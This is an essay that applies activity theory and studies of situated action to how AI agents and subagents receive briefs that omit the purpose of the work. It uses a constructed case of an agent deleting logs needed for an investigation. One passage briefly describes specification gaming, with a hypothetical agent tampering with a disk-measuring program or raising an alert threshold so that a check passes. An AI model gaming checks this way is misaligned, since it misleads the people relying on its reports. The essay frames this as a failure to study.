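# Specifying tasks for AI agents when meaning depends on the surrounding activity

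## Activities, actions and operations, and how AI agents are given tasks

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug or summarising a folder of contracts, by working out the steps from written instructions. These instructions often leave out the larger work that the task serves, so an agent can follow them exactly and still spoil that work. Activity theory, a school of psychology that began in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, is largely about how a task relates to the work around it. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) later adopted the theory, and its terms can describe fairly exactly what an agent's instructions contain and what they lack.

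### The beater and the hunt

The psychologist A. N. Leontiev (also spelled Leont'ev or Leontyev), a pupil of Lev Vygotsky, developed the theory's account of levels. In a passage from 1947, quoted at length in Engeström's *The Emergence of Learning Activity as a Historical Form of Human Learning* (1987), Leontiev imagines a prehistoric hunt. One member of the group, the beater, wants food or perhaps a hide to wear. He frightens the herd away from himself and toward other hunters lying in ambush, and his part ends there. Someone who watched only him would see a hungry man driving away his food. Leontiev writes that without the collective hunt, the beater's action would be "senseless and unjustified".

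Frightening the animals gets the beater food only because of his relationship with the other hunters, who kill the animals and give him a share. An observer who did not know about this arrangement could not discover the connection by studying the beater's movements more closely.

Leontiev (1978), in *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, makes the same point with the example of a man who wants food and spends his time preparing fishing equipment. He may fish with it himself or give it to others for a share of the catch. Either way, his motive, which is food, differs from his goal, which is the finished equipment. Leontiev attributes this difference to the division of labour. When people split up even a simple job, each produces an intermediate result that doesn't satisfy anyone's need by itself.

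### What governs each level

Leontiev distinguishes activities by their objects. An activity's object is the thing that meets some need, and he calls it the activity's true motive. "Motive" here means what a person is working toward, whether material or so far only imagined, rather than a mood or an urge. In his account every activity has a motive, and when none is apparent, he takes it to be hidden, possibly even from the person.

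An action is a process that a person directs toward a conscious goal, which is an idea of the result they are trying to achieve. The motive prompts the action and the goal guides it. For the beater, the hunt is the activity and frightening the game is the action.

An operation is the method someone uses to carry out an action, and the conditions at hand determine it. In Leontiev's example, a person who wants to take an object apart will cut it or saw it, depending on whether they have a knife or a saw. When the conditions change but the goal stays the same, only the operation changes.

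In *Activity Theory*, Bertelsen and Bødker (2003) link activities to the question "why", actions to "what" and operations to "how". They apply the questions to engineers who design alarm systems with a program for drawing Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system moves from one state to another. Kari Kuutti illustrated the same three levels with a software project, according to AcaWiki's summary of his chapter, *Activity Theory as a potential framework for human-computer interaction research*.

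| Level | What governs it | Question | Alarm engineers | Software project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Motive | Why? | Making good alarm systems | Completing the project |
| Action | Goal | What? | Building and verifying an alarm protocol | Programming a module |
| Operation | Conditions | How? | Moving arcs, pulling down menus | Using operating-system commands |

Leontiev argues that nothing remains of an activity if its actions are taken away, so the levels in the table are not boxes nested inside one another. The same conduct is an activity in relation to a motive and an action in relation to a goal. When the beater shouts at the herd, he is both hunting, which is the activity, and frightening game, which is the action. A complete list of the steps in a piece of work can therefore still leave out the activity, because the activity is not an additional step.

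### How the levels change places

When a learner driver shifts gears, shifting is the goal, and the driver pays attention to it. Later, the driver's goal is to change the car's speed, and shifting gears becomes one of the means. Shifting has then changed from an action into an operation. Leontiev observes that by this point it is as if gear-shifting did not exist for the driver's consciousness; the driver is climbing a hill or stopping at a particular place.

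It can sink further, out of the person altogether. Leontiev notes that a mechanism can do the shifting, and he expects most operations to end up as the work of machines sooner or later. He does not think this cuts them loose from human action. Someone who solves a problem with a calculator is still solving the problem, and the calculator's part belongs to that action just as the mental steps do. An AI agent fits this picture less comfortably than a gearbox does, because people hand it whole actions, with a goal to reach and freedom over the means. (Whether it could also have a motive is a separate dispute.)

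It is just as ordinary for a breakdown to turn an operation back into an action. Bertelsen and Bødker mention a keypad with a slightly unfamiliar layout, where a person who normally types a PIN without thinking has to stop and reconstruct it. They also observed both states among users of the Petri-net program. Students concentrated on formatting their diagrams, while one experienced user kept reformatting a diagram as he talked the researchers through something else on the screen.

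An action can also become an activity. In Leontiev's terms, this happens when someone begins an action for a further end and then continues it for its own sake, giving it its own motive. Conversely, an activity can lose its original motive and become an action within another activity. The wording of a step therefore doesn't determine whether it is an activity, an action or an operation. For example, "Run the tests" is an operation for a programmer who does it forty times a day, but an action with several sub-goals for a newcomer whose machine has no test software yet.

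### A task without a motive

While explaining operations, Leontiev defines a task as "a goal assigned in specific circumstances". The goal comes from the level of action, and the circumstances are the conditions that determine operations, but the definition does not mention the motive.

Leontiev's definition of a task is only half a sentence long, so we shouldn't read too much into its omission of the motive. He was describing how people act, and in the same chapter he insists that things serve as goals only within a system of activity. The definition can leave out the motive because the person who takes on the task normally belongs to the activity already. The beater, for example, knows that he is on a hunt. But Leontiev noticed that this breaks down in laboratory and classroom experiments, where the psychologist always gives the subject a "ready" goal and so never sees how people form goals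 out of the work they are doing. An AI agent given a written instruction is more like the subject of such an experiment than like the beater.

How much the omission matters depends on how much the motive adds once the goal is known. Leontiev gives the example of a person whose goal is to arrive at "point N". The person may have entirely different motives for going there, and the same trip then realises entirely different activities. One motive can also lead to many different goals. The motive makes no visible difference if the road is open and the traveller arrives, but it largely determines what to do next if the road is closed. A traveller who meant to give a friend some news can telephone instead, while one who is bringing the friend medicine has to find another road. Somebody who knows only "go to point N" has no grounds for choosing between these.

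Leontiev's notion of motive has a weakness that matters to anyone trying to write "the motive" into an instruction. In the hunt everybody wants to eat, so the members' needs match the object of the common work, but in a firm they do not. Blunden (2022), in *What constitutes "an activity"?*, considers a wage worker who works for the pay and an owner who wants the capital to grow, while the product meets someone else's need. Leontiev dealt with such cases by separating the motive that really moves a person from one that the person merely understands, and he treated the social need as the objective motive. Blunden finds this implausible because it presents a social demand as a psychological concept, which then no longer explains why anyone acts. Blunden would rather speak of projects, in which people with different motives collaborate, and would identify a project's object by studying the end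 they are working toward together.

Blunden's version seems more useful for instructions. The "why" that a task lacks is the purpose of the joint work, not anyone's private reason for working. A programmer who asks for a repair to a login page may be working for a salary, but whoever makes the repair needs to know that customers cannot log in. The criticism also implies that when collaborators disagree about the purpose, there may be no single "why" to write down.

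### From psychology to computer use

Activity theory reached computing through Scandinavia, where researchers were studying computers in workplaces in the early 1980s. Bertelsen and Bødker recall that the cognitive science then dominant in HCI mostly concerned one user at one machine, and had little to offer on cooperation or on the materials people worked on through the screen. According to Kaptelinin's chapter *Activity Theory*, which itself did much to connect HCI with the original Russian work, Susanne Bødker was the first Western researcher to present the theory to the HCI community. Kuutti argued that an activity is the "minimal meaningful context" for understanding what someone does with a computer. Bonnie Nardi edited the book that collected this work in 1996. In its opening chapter, *Activity Theory and Human-Computer Interaction*, she hoped above all for a common vocabulary that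 would let studies of different workplaces build on one another. She acknowledged that activity theory is a tool for description and not a strongly predictive theory. She also reported that a major American journal had recently turned down a set of papers on it because the theory looked hard to learn and its benefits had yet to be shown in empirical studies.

Some of what these writers added applies directly to the point N case. Kaptelinin explains why an observer needs to know whether behaviour is oriented to a motive, a goal or conditions. When familiar conditions change, people often adapt without noticing. When something blocks a goal, they set a new one based on their motive, and an observer can predict it if the motive has stayed the same. When something frustrates the motive itself, people become upset and their behaviour is least predictable.

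Nardi recalls a 1983 study by Thomas Malone of how people organise their offices. Someone who arranges papers on a desk may want to find them later or may want to see them as reminders. An observer cannot tell which without asking. A colleague who tried to help by filing everything alphabetically in a cabinet would make the papers easier to find, but would ruin the system if the person relied on seeing them as reminders.

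### What an AI agent sees

An AI agent here means a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text) running in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, calls a tool that opens a file or runs a command, receives the result as text, and continues until it reports that the job is done. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is a convenient example because the company publishes unusually detailed accounts of what information the agent has at each moment.

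Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent has only the information in its context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If someone explained in last week's meeting why a customer complained, the agent won't have that information unless somebody writes it down or a tool can fetch it.

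Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated session on a software project, with a window of 200,000 tokens. (Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives one million as the default for Anthropic's newer models.) About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including Anthropic's general instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions, and a project file of the team's conventions and build commands. The user then types a 45-token request to fix a bug that locks people out with an error after the site renews their login. The agent reads four files, searches the code, and finds that the program cancels the old credential too early. It corrects the order, adds a test to catch the fault if it returns, and runs the test suite.

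Next the user writes, "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it". A subagent is an agent that works on one part of a task for another agent, in a separate context window. The agent that divides the task and hands out the parts is the orchestrator. Its written message to a subagent is called a brief, as is a person's written instruction to an agent. Here the brief is, "Research session timeout handling in this codebase." The subagent starts with this brief, a short set of general instructions, its own copy of the project file, and its tools. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420 tokens of findings, which the orchestrator uses to write the fix.

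Companies use subagents largely because of that ratio. The bulky reading stays out of the main context window, and the orchestrator receives only the conclusion. The trade site Findy describes this as a general pattern, not specific to any one product.

Leontiev's levels fit the episode fairly well. Opening the configuration files is an operation. Finding out how the program handles timeouts is an action, and the brief states its goal. The user wanted the research in order to make a repair, but the brief omits the words "then fix it". Anthropic may have shortened the brief for display, since the simulation allots it 120 tokens and the quoted sentence needs far fewer. But the activity is missing even from the user's own message, which does not mention what is wrong with the timeouts. A bank might want idle sessions to end sooner, while a clinic whose staff keep losing half-typed notes would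 want them to last longer. "Fix it" covers both, much as "go to point N" covers the news and the medicine. There was room to explain, since a sentence about the clinic would take perhaps thirty tokens out of 200,000.

Such a sentence could also go outside the brief, because an agent's task specification is everything it receives that specifies what to do, including files, constraints and tests as well as the message itself. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent does not see the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, or the files the orchestrator has already read. It does normally load the project file, so a team that records the purpose of its work there gets that purpose to most subagents without anyone repeating it. Two built-in research subagents skip the file to save time and money, and Anthropic advises users to restate in the request any rule that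 has to reach them. A variant called the fork inherits the whole conversation.

Since version 2.1.172 of Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. Unless it is a fork, each subagent starts from a brief that the agent above it wrote, so an agent at the fifth level may be working from the fifth rewriting of the user's request.

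## Why written plans and instructions fall short of the work they describe

When a brief omits the purpose of the work, writing a longer one often helps. But decades before there were AI agents, researchers who watched people follow instructions concluded that whoever carries out an instruction always has to fill in some of what it leaves out, however detailed it is.

### A photocopier that was too complicated

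In the early 1980s, Xerox advertised a large photocopier by showing a figure in a white lab coat and assuring users that they only had to press a green button. Customers complained that the machine was "too complicated". In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the second edition of a 1987 book, Suchman recalls investigating the complaint as a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers there and filmed scientists and engineers trying to use it, and they had trouble too. She concluded that the machine was difficult because it was unfamiliar, since these users had plenty of technical knowledge.

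Her colleagues meanwhile built a help system for the copier, and her best-known study is of people using it. The user first answered on-screen questions about whether the original was a bound document, how many copies to make, and whether to print on both sides. The system used the answers to select a plan, meaning a fixed procedure for that kind of job, and displayed the instructions a few at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing a button, and that action brought up the next screen.

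The program could also skip steps. After each change it started from the end of the procedure and worked backward until it reached a requirement that the machine's current state did not meet. If someone repeated a job with the book still on the glass and the cover closed, the program did not repeat the instructions for putting it there. Users found this so natural that they didn't notice it.

The sensors registered covers, trays and buttons, but not the text on a page, the number of pages in a document, or anything people said. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a 1986 talk reprinted with a new afterword, compares this to seeing the user's actions "through a pin-hole". To find out what the sensors missed, she filmed newcomers working in pairs, because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. She then arranged the transcripts in columns to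 compare what the users did and said with the small part of it that the machine detected.

### Four copies of the first page

In one session, a pair wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The copier's document handler takes a whole stack, and the instructions on the screen were to put in all their originals. The pair seem not to have read this. Older copiers took one page at a time, and the pair put in only one page.

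| What the users did | What the sensors registered | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|
| Put page one in the handler | A document in the handler | Press Start to make four copies |
| Pressed Start and got four copies | A finished job | Remove the originals from the handler |
| Took out page one | An empty handler | Remove the copies from the output tray |
| Put in page two | A document in the handler | Remove the originals from the handler |

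When the copies came out, one of the users asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have spotted the mistake. She saw a message on the screen that the copying was finished, which fit her understanding of the job as well as the designer's, so she went on to page two. When an instruction then appeared to remove the original, she decided she had already done so by moving page one out of the way. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program would not continue until somebody emptied the handler.

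Every check the designer had built in gave the right result at the moment of the mistake. The designer could have added a warning for single sheets, but it would also have appeared when someone copied a one-page letter. Inserting a single sheet was a mistake only because of the other two pages, which were outside the machine.

Another pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which required making a loose-leaf master copy first. They made the master, but the final copies came out in the wrong order, so they started again. They left their answers to the opening questions unchanged because they were still making copies of a bound document, and the program sent them back to copying the book. Eventually they returned to the question of whether the document was bound and decided, "Not anymore." Their original answer was right for the whole job but wrong for the current step, which was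 copying the loose-leaf master. Suchman comments that any statement of intent is part of larger purposes and contains smaller ones.

She chose tasks that she knew gave new users trouble, and everyone in the recordings was new to the system, so we can't use the tapes to estimate how common such misunderstandings were. But they show, in more detail than a survey could, how a misunderstanding gets past a set of checks.

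### What instructions leave to the reader

Suchman's claim applies well beyond this copier. She uses the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's phrase "irremediable incompleteness" to describe instructions, because they name objects and actions in standard terms that the reader has to match to the particular things in front of them. Several pairs misunderstood the instruction "Slide the document cover left." They took the document cover to be the whole hinged unit and closed that instead. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so an earlier instruction reappeared, and some of them took the change of screen to mean they had got it right. A definition of "document cover" would have helped, but the reader would have had to match its words to parts of the machine too.

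Suchman argues that even when everything goes according to plan, the person carrying it out supplies abilities that the plan doesn't and couldn't specify. A shopper who brings home everything on the list has still had to find the aisles and choose between brands. Many readers took Suchman to mean that plans work until something goes wrong and people then improvise, which she calls a mistranslation.

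Put this way, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because any success can be explained by saying that someone filled in the rest of the instruction on the spot. A more useful question is how much a given instruction leaves to the reader and whether the reader can get help with it. Julie Burke's 1982 dissertation, which Suchman drew on, offers some evidence. In it, instructors guided an apprentice through assembling a toy water pump, either face to face, by telephone, on tape or in writing. Whether the apprentice could respond mattered more than whether the instructors spoke or wrote. Face to face, the instructors started with very short descriptions and watched to see whether these were enough. When the apprentice could not reply, they tended to describe too much, apparently trying to head off every possible difficulty. Someone who writes a brief for an agent that will not ask questions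 is in the same position.

### Vera and Simon's reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon answered Suchman and like-minded researchers in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993. Simon was a founder of AI, and the planning research that Suchman criticised owed a good deal to him. That research treated thinking as manipulating symbols and acting as executing a plan made of them. Vera and Simon argued that a symbolic system could do everything called situated action. A program can take in new information from its surroundings, represent it in symbols and revise its plan, and they pointed to symbolic programs that already handled fast-changing environments. They added that the systems others presented as acting without plans or representations were full of symbols.

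Suchman can accept that such programs are possible. Bardram (1997), in *Plans as Situated Action*, reports that at a 1996 conference she called the idea that plans do not exist a typical misreading of her work. He also quotes her 1987 book, which describes a plan as "an artifact of our reasoning about action" rather than as what generates the action. Vera and Simon were asking whether a symbolic system could behave flexibly, while Suchman was asking whether the plan explains the behaviour. A program might adapt well to an unexpected obstacle even though its initial plan contained nothing about that obstacle.

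AI agents have since strengthened Vera and Simon's side of the argument, although they run on neural networks rather than the hand-built symbol systems the two had in mind. An agent can write itself a plan, read an error message and change the plan. In her 2021 afterword, Suchman still called fitting plans to circumstances a "profound, and unsolved, problem" for machines, but today's agents do much of what she thought was missing. Her point that a machine sees its user's activity only through a pinhole has held up better. A current model would easily understand that somebody was feeding in a three-page document one page at a time, but only if something in its context window showed that there were three pages.

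### Plans on a hospital ward

Organisations put a lot of effort into making plans, which is odd if plans don't determine what people do. Jakob Bardram, a computer scientist at Aarhus University, called this the "planning paradox" and studied it at a Danish hospital, mainly on a ward for patients with diabetes and similar conditions. The staff constantly had to adjust to circumstances, but they also relied on written plans all day. Without a treatment plan, the physician in charge would have had to explain the illness and the intended cure to everyone involved.

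The ward had a standard list of tests to order first for a suspected disease. The list for osteoarthritis might include an X-ray of the hip. In Bardram's example, if a patient called Mr. Jones has nothing wrong with his hips, the staff may skip the X-ray and perhaps add a blood test. A separate card records the tests they actually order for him. The nurses on duty also wrote a new care plan every afternoon, based on the overall treatment and the patient's condition that day. Three shifts worked from this plan over the next 24 hours.

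Bardram concludes that planning is part of the work rather than a step before it, and calls this "situated planning". People notice that certain situations recur, write down what to expect, adapt this to the case at hand, and revise the plan when things turn out differently. Some of the hospital's records list only departures from the standard treatment, because those are the cases staff can learn from.

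Bardram disagrees with Suchman less than it first appears, since she also describes plans as resources for action. He adds an account of how a plan becomes a good resource, which is the part a software designer needs. He also observes that a doctor may request an X-ray either to make a diagnosis or to prepare for surgery. Someone who saw only the request could not judge whether it was safe to drop. The person who skips Mr. Jones's X-ray can make that judgment because they know what the list of tests is for.

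### Software that enforces a plan

A workflow system is a program that passes documents and tasks around an organisation in a set order. In the 1990s, an analyst or administrator usually modelled the process first, employees then carried it out, and the software treated any departure from the model as an exception. Bardram objects that departures are an ordinary part of work and the main source of better plans. In his view, the people doing the work should be able to change the plan as they go.

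He built a prototype along these lines, the Patient Scheduler, for booking examinations across hospital departments. Staff could turn any appointment into a template, collect templates into a programme of tests, and apply the programme to a patient. Before sending the requests, they could change or delete any of them, including Mr. Jones's X-ray. Each programme came with a written description of the cases it suited, and the user had to decide whether the patient was one of them. A significant gap was that once a user had applied a programme, nobody could trace the appointments back to it, so the software could not show where the treatment had departed from the plan. Such tracing came up repeatedly in the design sessions as a central requirement.

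Bardram (1998), in *Collaboration, Coordination, and Computer Support*, reports evaluating the prototype in many design meetings with healthcare workers. Such meetings can show whether staff recognise their own work in the software, but not what happens to a ward's plans after busy people have been editing them for a year.

Organisations also enforce plans for reasons that have little to do with getting the work done. A hospital has to treat its patients and account for the treatment, and a workflow system usually serves both purposes. Bardram cites a study of a print shop where the software helped managers track jobs but got in the way of the printers, who were trying to keep the work flowing smoothly. He wants designers to recognise both purposes. He lets the division of work and the system's access rights determine who may alter a plan, but says little about steps that nobody should be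 able to skip.

It seems possible to give people considerable freedom over a plan as long as they record what they did, much as the ward did with its examination cards. What doesn't seem possible is to settle everything by approving the plan. (This holds equally for a person reviewing an AI agent's plan, who cannot see in it what the agent will do when a patient's hips turn out to be fine.)

### Breakdowns and shifts of focus

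People often discover what a plan left out through a breakdown, when they suddenly have to pay attention to a tool they had been using without thought, as happened with the unfamiliar keypad. Bertelsen and Bødker, drawing on Bødker's earlier work, treat breakdowns as one kind of focus shift, a movement of attention from one object to another. Other shifts are deliberate, as when someone glances at a list to see what comes next. For each shift, the analyst asks where the person's attention was, where it went, whether the shift was deliberate, and which aspect of the tool was involved.

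In these terms, the problem with the photocopier was that loading a single page caused no breakdown. The pair carried on until the machine stopped responding as they expected, and by then they had little chance of working out where they had gone wrong.

Bertelsen and Bødker apply the method to a recording from the Petri-net project, in which a student they call Mary uses the diagram program for the first time. She is doing a class exercise and has to create a text box to see a report on her diagram. Her attention shifts eight times in about half a minute. Some of the time it is on the exercise sheet, the diagram or the report, which are all part of what she is trying to do. The rest of the time it is on the program's text box, menus, dialogue box and prompts. Large windows pop up over the diagram, and she struggles to remember which of the long menus contains what she needs.

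In 2000, Wendy Mackay and colleagues, who were working on the redesign of the same program, analysed a longer excerpt. According to the textbook *Interaction Design*, they found 19 shifts of attention in four minutes between the task and different parts of the interface. That is about a third of Mary's rate, but both clips are short and the number depends on what the analyst counts as a shift. The total also includes both deliberate shifts and breakdowns. More interestingly, they also found that some users spent so much time on these shifts that they lost track of what they had set out to do.

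### Computers that keep track of activities

An ordinary computer desktop does little to help someone who has lost track of what they were doing. It sorts things by folder and program, so the materials for one piece of work may be spread over a document folder, a mailbox and a web browser. Some researchers influenced by activity theory tried to have the computer store the piece of work itself.

Victor Kaptelinin's UMEA system, presented in 2003, kept a pool of documents, folders, web addresses and contacts for each project. Users named a project and indicated when they were working on it, and the program added whatever they opened to that project's pool. This took much less effort than filing everything by hand, but users had to remember to declare every change of project. If someone answered a quick question about another job without switching, the material went into the wrong pool.

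Bardram later developed activity-based computing, also for hospitals. It represented an activity, such as the treatment of one patient, as a bundle of programs and data stored with their current state. A doctor could suspend the bundle on one machine, resume it on another, or share it with a colleague. Someone still had to create the activity and keep the right programs and data in it, and the programs had to be able to save and restore their state.

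Both systems mainly stored the materials of an activity. A bundle might contain a patient's X-rays and medication chart, but unless someone had typed the purpose into its name, users couldn't tell from it whether the doctor had opened them to make a diagnosis or to prepare for an operation. The Patient Scheduler had recorded a little more about purpose in its written descriptions of when a set of tests was suitable, but the program could only display them.

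## Steps that follow their instructions but defeat the purpose

An AI agent working from a short brief often doesn't know the purpose of its task, like someone who sees a doctor's request for an X-ray but not the reason for it. The agent may then commit an activity-level failure, which is a step that meets its own instruction, sometimes very well, but works against the activity it should serve.

### A definition in symbols

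Let *s* be the step, meaning what the agent did and the result. Let *g* be the goal in the agent's instructions, and *c* the conditions, including any stated limits and the state of the files and machines the agent is working on. Let *a* be the activity that the step should serve.

Now imagine a competent reviewer. OK(*s* | *g*, *c*) is her verdict on the step when she knows only the goal and the conditions (the bar means "given"). OK(*s* | *g*, *c*, *a*) is her verdict once she also knows the activity. The step is an activity-level failure when

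OK(*s* | *g*, *c*) = yes, but OK(*s* | *g*, *c*, *a*) = no.

In both halves of the definition, the agent does the same thing and only the reviewer's knowledge changes. The definition relies on a competent reviewer so that sloppy work that happens to pass an automatic check doesn't qualify. It doesn't assign blame, because the agent may have had no way of knowing about the activity. It also doesn't require the agent to have a motive, since the activity is other people's work.

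In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the requirements a user states from the true requirements of the task, r₁ to rₙ. Each r is 1 if the finished work meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They define the outcome as the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, so a single unmet requirement makes it 0.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. A module that does this meets the stated requirement, but it charges customers twice, because the shop's records show that the timed-out payments usually went through and only the confirmation was lost. Liu and colleagues deliberately study cases in which the agent could have discovered the true requirement from the project. The definition of activity-level failure also covers cases in which nothing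 in the project would have revealed it.

### Deleting the old logs

In a constructed example, an engineer writes to an agent, "Free at least 50 GB on the log server. Logs older than 30 days can go." Logs are files in which programs record what they did and when. The disk is nearly full, the old logs take up 60 GB, and no running program has them open. The agent checks the dates, deletes the logs older than 30 days, measures the disk again and reports that it has freed 60 GB. A reviewer who knows the goal and the conditions would approve.

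The engineer wanted the space so that the team could switch on more detailed logging and trace a fault. Some customers' addresses have been changing by themselves, and that morning a colleague worked out that this began with a software release 41 days ago. The team needs the logs from around the release to see which program made the first wrong change, but the agent deleted the only copy to free the space.

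The agent could have freed just as much space by moving the old logs to another server.

| What the clean-up is for | Delete the old logs | Move them to another server |
|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep; nobody reads the old logs | Acceptable | Acceptable, but uses storage |
| Tracing a fault that began 41 days ago | Destroys the evidence | Acceptable |
| Tracing a fault that began last week | Acceptable | Acceptable |
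| Keeping a promise to hold customer data for 30 days at most | Acceptable | Breaks the promise |

Both clean-ups serve an investigation, but the two faults get different verdicts, so the agent would need to know more than the general kind of work. The last row shows that the cautious option is not always safe. Moving files is the wrong choice when the purpose is to get rid of them, even though it looks more careful than deleting them.

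The agent's record of a deletion would be the same in all four cases. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, argues that one can't tell from an isolated action whether an agent behaved appropriately, and proposes judging the whole episode in which the agent noticed, weighed and acted. A longer record would help here only if it mentioned the investigation. The paper is also mainly about whether and when an agent should act without being asked, whereas this agent was carrying out a direct request.

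One weakness of the definition is that whether a step counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the activity. Suppose the engineer only wanted a tidy disk, and the investigators belonged to another team. The deletion would then help the engineer's work and harm the investigators'. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the term counterfinality for actions that advance one objective while impeding another. The deletion would be a failure if the activity is running the service, which includes both teams, but not if it is only the engineer's tidying. Anyone applying the definition should therefore name the activity in advance, because otherwise they can get whichever answer they like by widening or narrowing the activity.

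### Similar failures

If the agent had freed only 20 GB, or had deleted this week's logs by mistake, it would have shown a lack of skill, and the reviewer would have rejected the work without hearing about any investigation. The distinction is harder to draw when the agent has information about the purpose and doesn't use it. If its context window had contained a ticket about the address fault, including the release date, the deletion would still have been an activity-level failure, but poor reasoning would have caused it. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a failure came from poor reasoning or missing context. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation for software users, some failures that looked like a poor grasp of the reader may have come from missing context about how people use the software.

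An instruction is ambiguous when its words have more than one reading. "Delete the old logs" is ambiguous if the server holds logs from a discontinued program as well as logs that are merely old, and the agent can ask which the engineer means. "Logs older than 30 days" has only one reading, so the agent would have to ask what the freed space is for. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a case somewhere between these, in which someone at a medical appointment tells an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb. Silencing every call is a normal use of that setting, but the person may want emergency contacts to get through. One could call the instruction ambiguous about exceptions, or clear but missing its purpose. Which description we choose matters little, because asking about either the exceptions or the purpose would show which calls the person wants to receive.

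In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its intent. For example, it might tamper with the program that measures the disk so that the program reports 50 GB free when nothing has changed. The reviewer would need to know only the goal to reject this, whereas the agent that deleted the logs did free the space. A borderline case is an agent that is told "Get the disk alert to stop" and raises the alert's threshold from 90% full to 98%. The reviewer can't tell whether this is gaming without knowing the activity. It is a sensible repair if the alert has been going off needlessly on a disk that never fills up, but it is gaming if the team is worried about running out of space.

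Goal drift is a gradual departure from the original objective over a long run. The agent in the example doesn't drift, since it keeps the same goal throughout. But another agent might know about the investigation at the start, work for hours, then condense its history to save room and keep only the line about 50 GB. It would still be following its instructions but would have lost track of their purpose, so the deletion would be a case of goal drift as well as a step that defeats the purpose. The same failure can occur without any change in the agent if the surrounding activity changes, as when someone opens an investigation while a standing instruction to delete old logs every night is still in effect.

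A user's mistaken belief can produce a similar result. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stops because it can't find a package, and a user who asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already on the computer, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate set-up with its own packages. Reinstalling the package follows the instruction but doesn't fix the problem. The error message makes it obvious that the user wants the program to run, but the user is wrong about one of the conditions. A reviewer who knew all the conditions would object immediately.

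### The argument, premise by premise

The log example establishes only that activity-level failures are possible. The claim that AI agents are prone to them rests on a longer argument:

1. One action can serve several activities.
2. The right way to perform it depends on the activity.
3. Task specifications usually state only a goal and conditions.
4. People recover the rest from taking part in the work.
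5. Agents often cannot.

If all of this is true, even agents that are skilled at each step will sometimes follow their instructions and defeat the purpose.

The idea that one action can serve several activities comes almost word for word from Leontiev's *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, which illustrates it with a traveller to point N. Molinaro and colleagues give an office example, in which a request to summarise a report may call for a different format depending on whether the person is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project. Accepting this idea doesn't require accepting the rest of activity theory, only that people do the same thing for different reasons.

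The right performance depends on the activity for some instructions and not for others. Renaming a variable throughout a program is the same job whatever the program is for. In other cases the acceptable performances differ but overlap. Write S(*a*) for the set of performances that are acceptable for activity *a*. Going by the table, S(upkeep) = {delete, move} and S(old fault) = {move}. An agent that had to allow for just these two activities could move the logs without knowing which one it was serving. But S(promise) = {delete}, so

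S(old fault) ∩ S(promise) = ∅,

where ∩ means what two sets have in common and ∅ is the empty set. No amount of care can then replace knowledge of the activity. The premise matters most when the plausible activities call for opposite treatment and the agent can't undo its choice. Examples can't settle how common such instructions are.

The premise that task specifications usually leave out the motive is harder to support than it looks. Leontiev's definition of a task doesn't include the motive, but that isn't evidence of what people write. Molinaro and colleagues state that information about why someone is pursuing a task is "typically missing" from what AI systems receive. They argue for storing it but don't count how often it is absent. Liu and colleagues counted a similar omission in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges between users and coding agents. They found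 that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary. Ruan and colleagues found that about 47% of the SWE-chat instructions they examined were incomplete or incorrect.

These two estimates are not independent, because the teams share several members. A missing requirement is also not quite the same as a missing purpose. The engineer could have written "so that we can trace the address fault" and forgotten to say which logs the investigators needed, or could have listed every file to keep without giving a reason. The figures make the premise plausible for programming work, but they don't show that the purpose is usually missing.

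People often recover what an instruction leaves out. Molinaro and colleagues attribute this to shared experience, tacit knowledge and opportunities for clarification. A member of the engineer's team might have heard about the address fault over lunch, but a contractor brought in for one afternoon and given the same two sentences would probably delete the logs too. Taking part in the work helps people fill these gaps, so the relevant contrast is between participants and outsiders. Even participants don't always know the whole purpose. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond and others in which people often omitted objectives that they later recognised as important.

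Whether an agent is an outsider depends on how people set it up, and subagents often are outsiders. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a research system in which each subagent starts with only its brief. They require each brief to explain why the subtask matters because, they report, subagents given only a task instruction tend to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the orchestrator has already confirmed.

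Other agents can reach the information but don't use it. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on long-running work, some agents treated a message as a standalone request even though it depended on earlier sessions. Liu and colleagues judged that agents could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. For these cases, "often do not" is more accurate than "often cannot". The argument still works with the weaker wording, but it then implies that agents will fail less as models improve.

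### Could a capable model infer the purpose?

One objection is that better models will solve this problem. Language models learn from a great deal of text about how offices and computer systems work. An agent that read the payment records would see why a simple retry was dangerous. An agent that searched the team's tickets before deleting anything might find the address fault. Current models do this unreliably. When Liu and colleagues gave eight frontier models partial instructions instead of full ones, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, although the models could have discovered everything that was missing. Better training may well narrow that gap.

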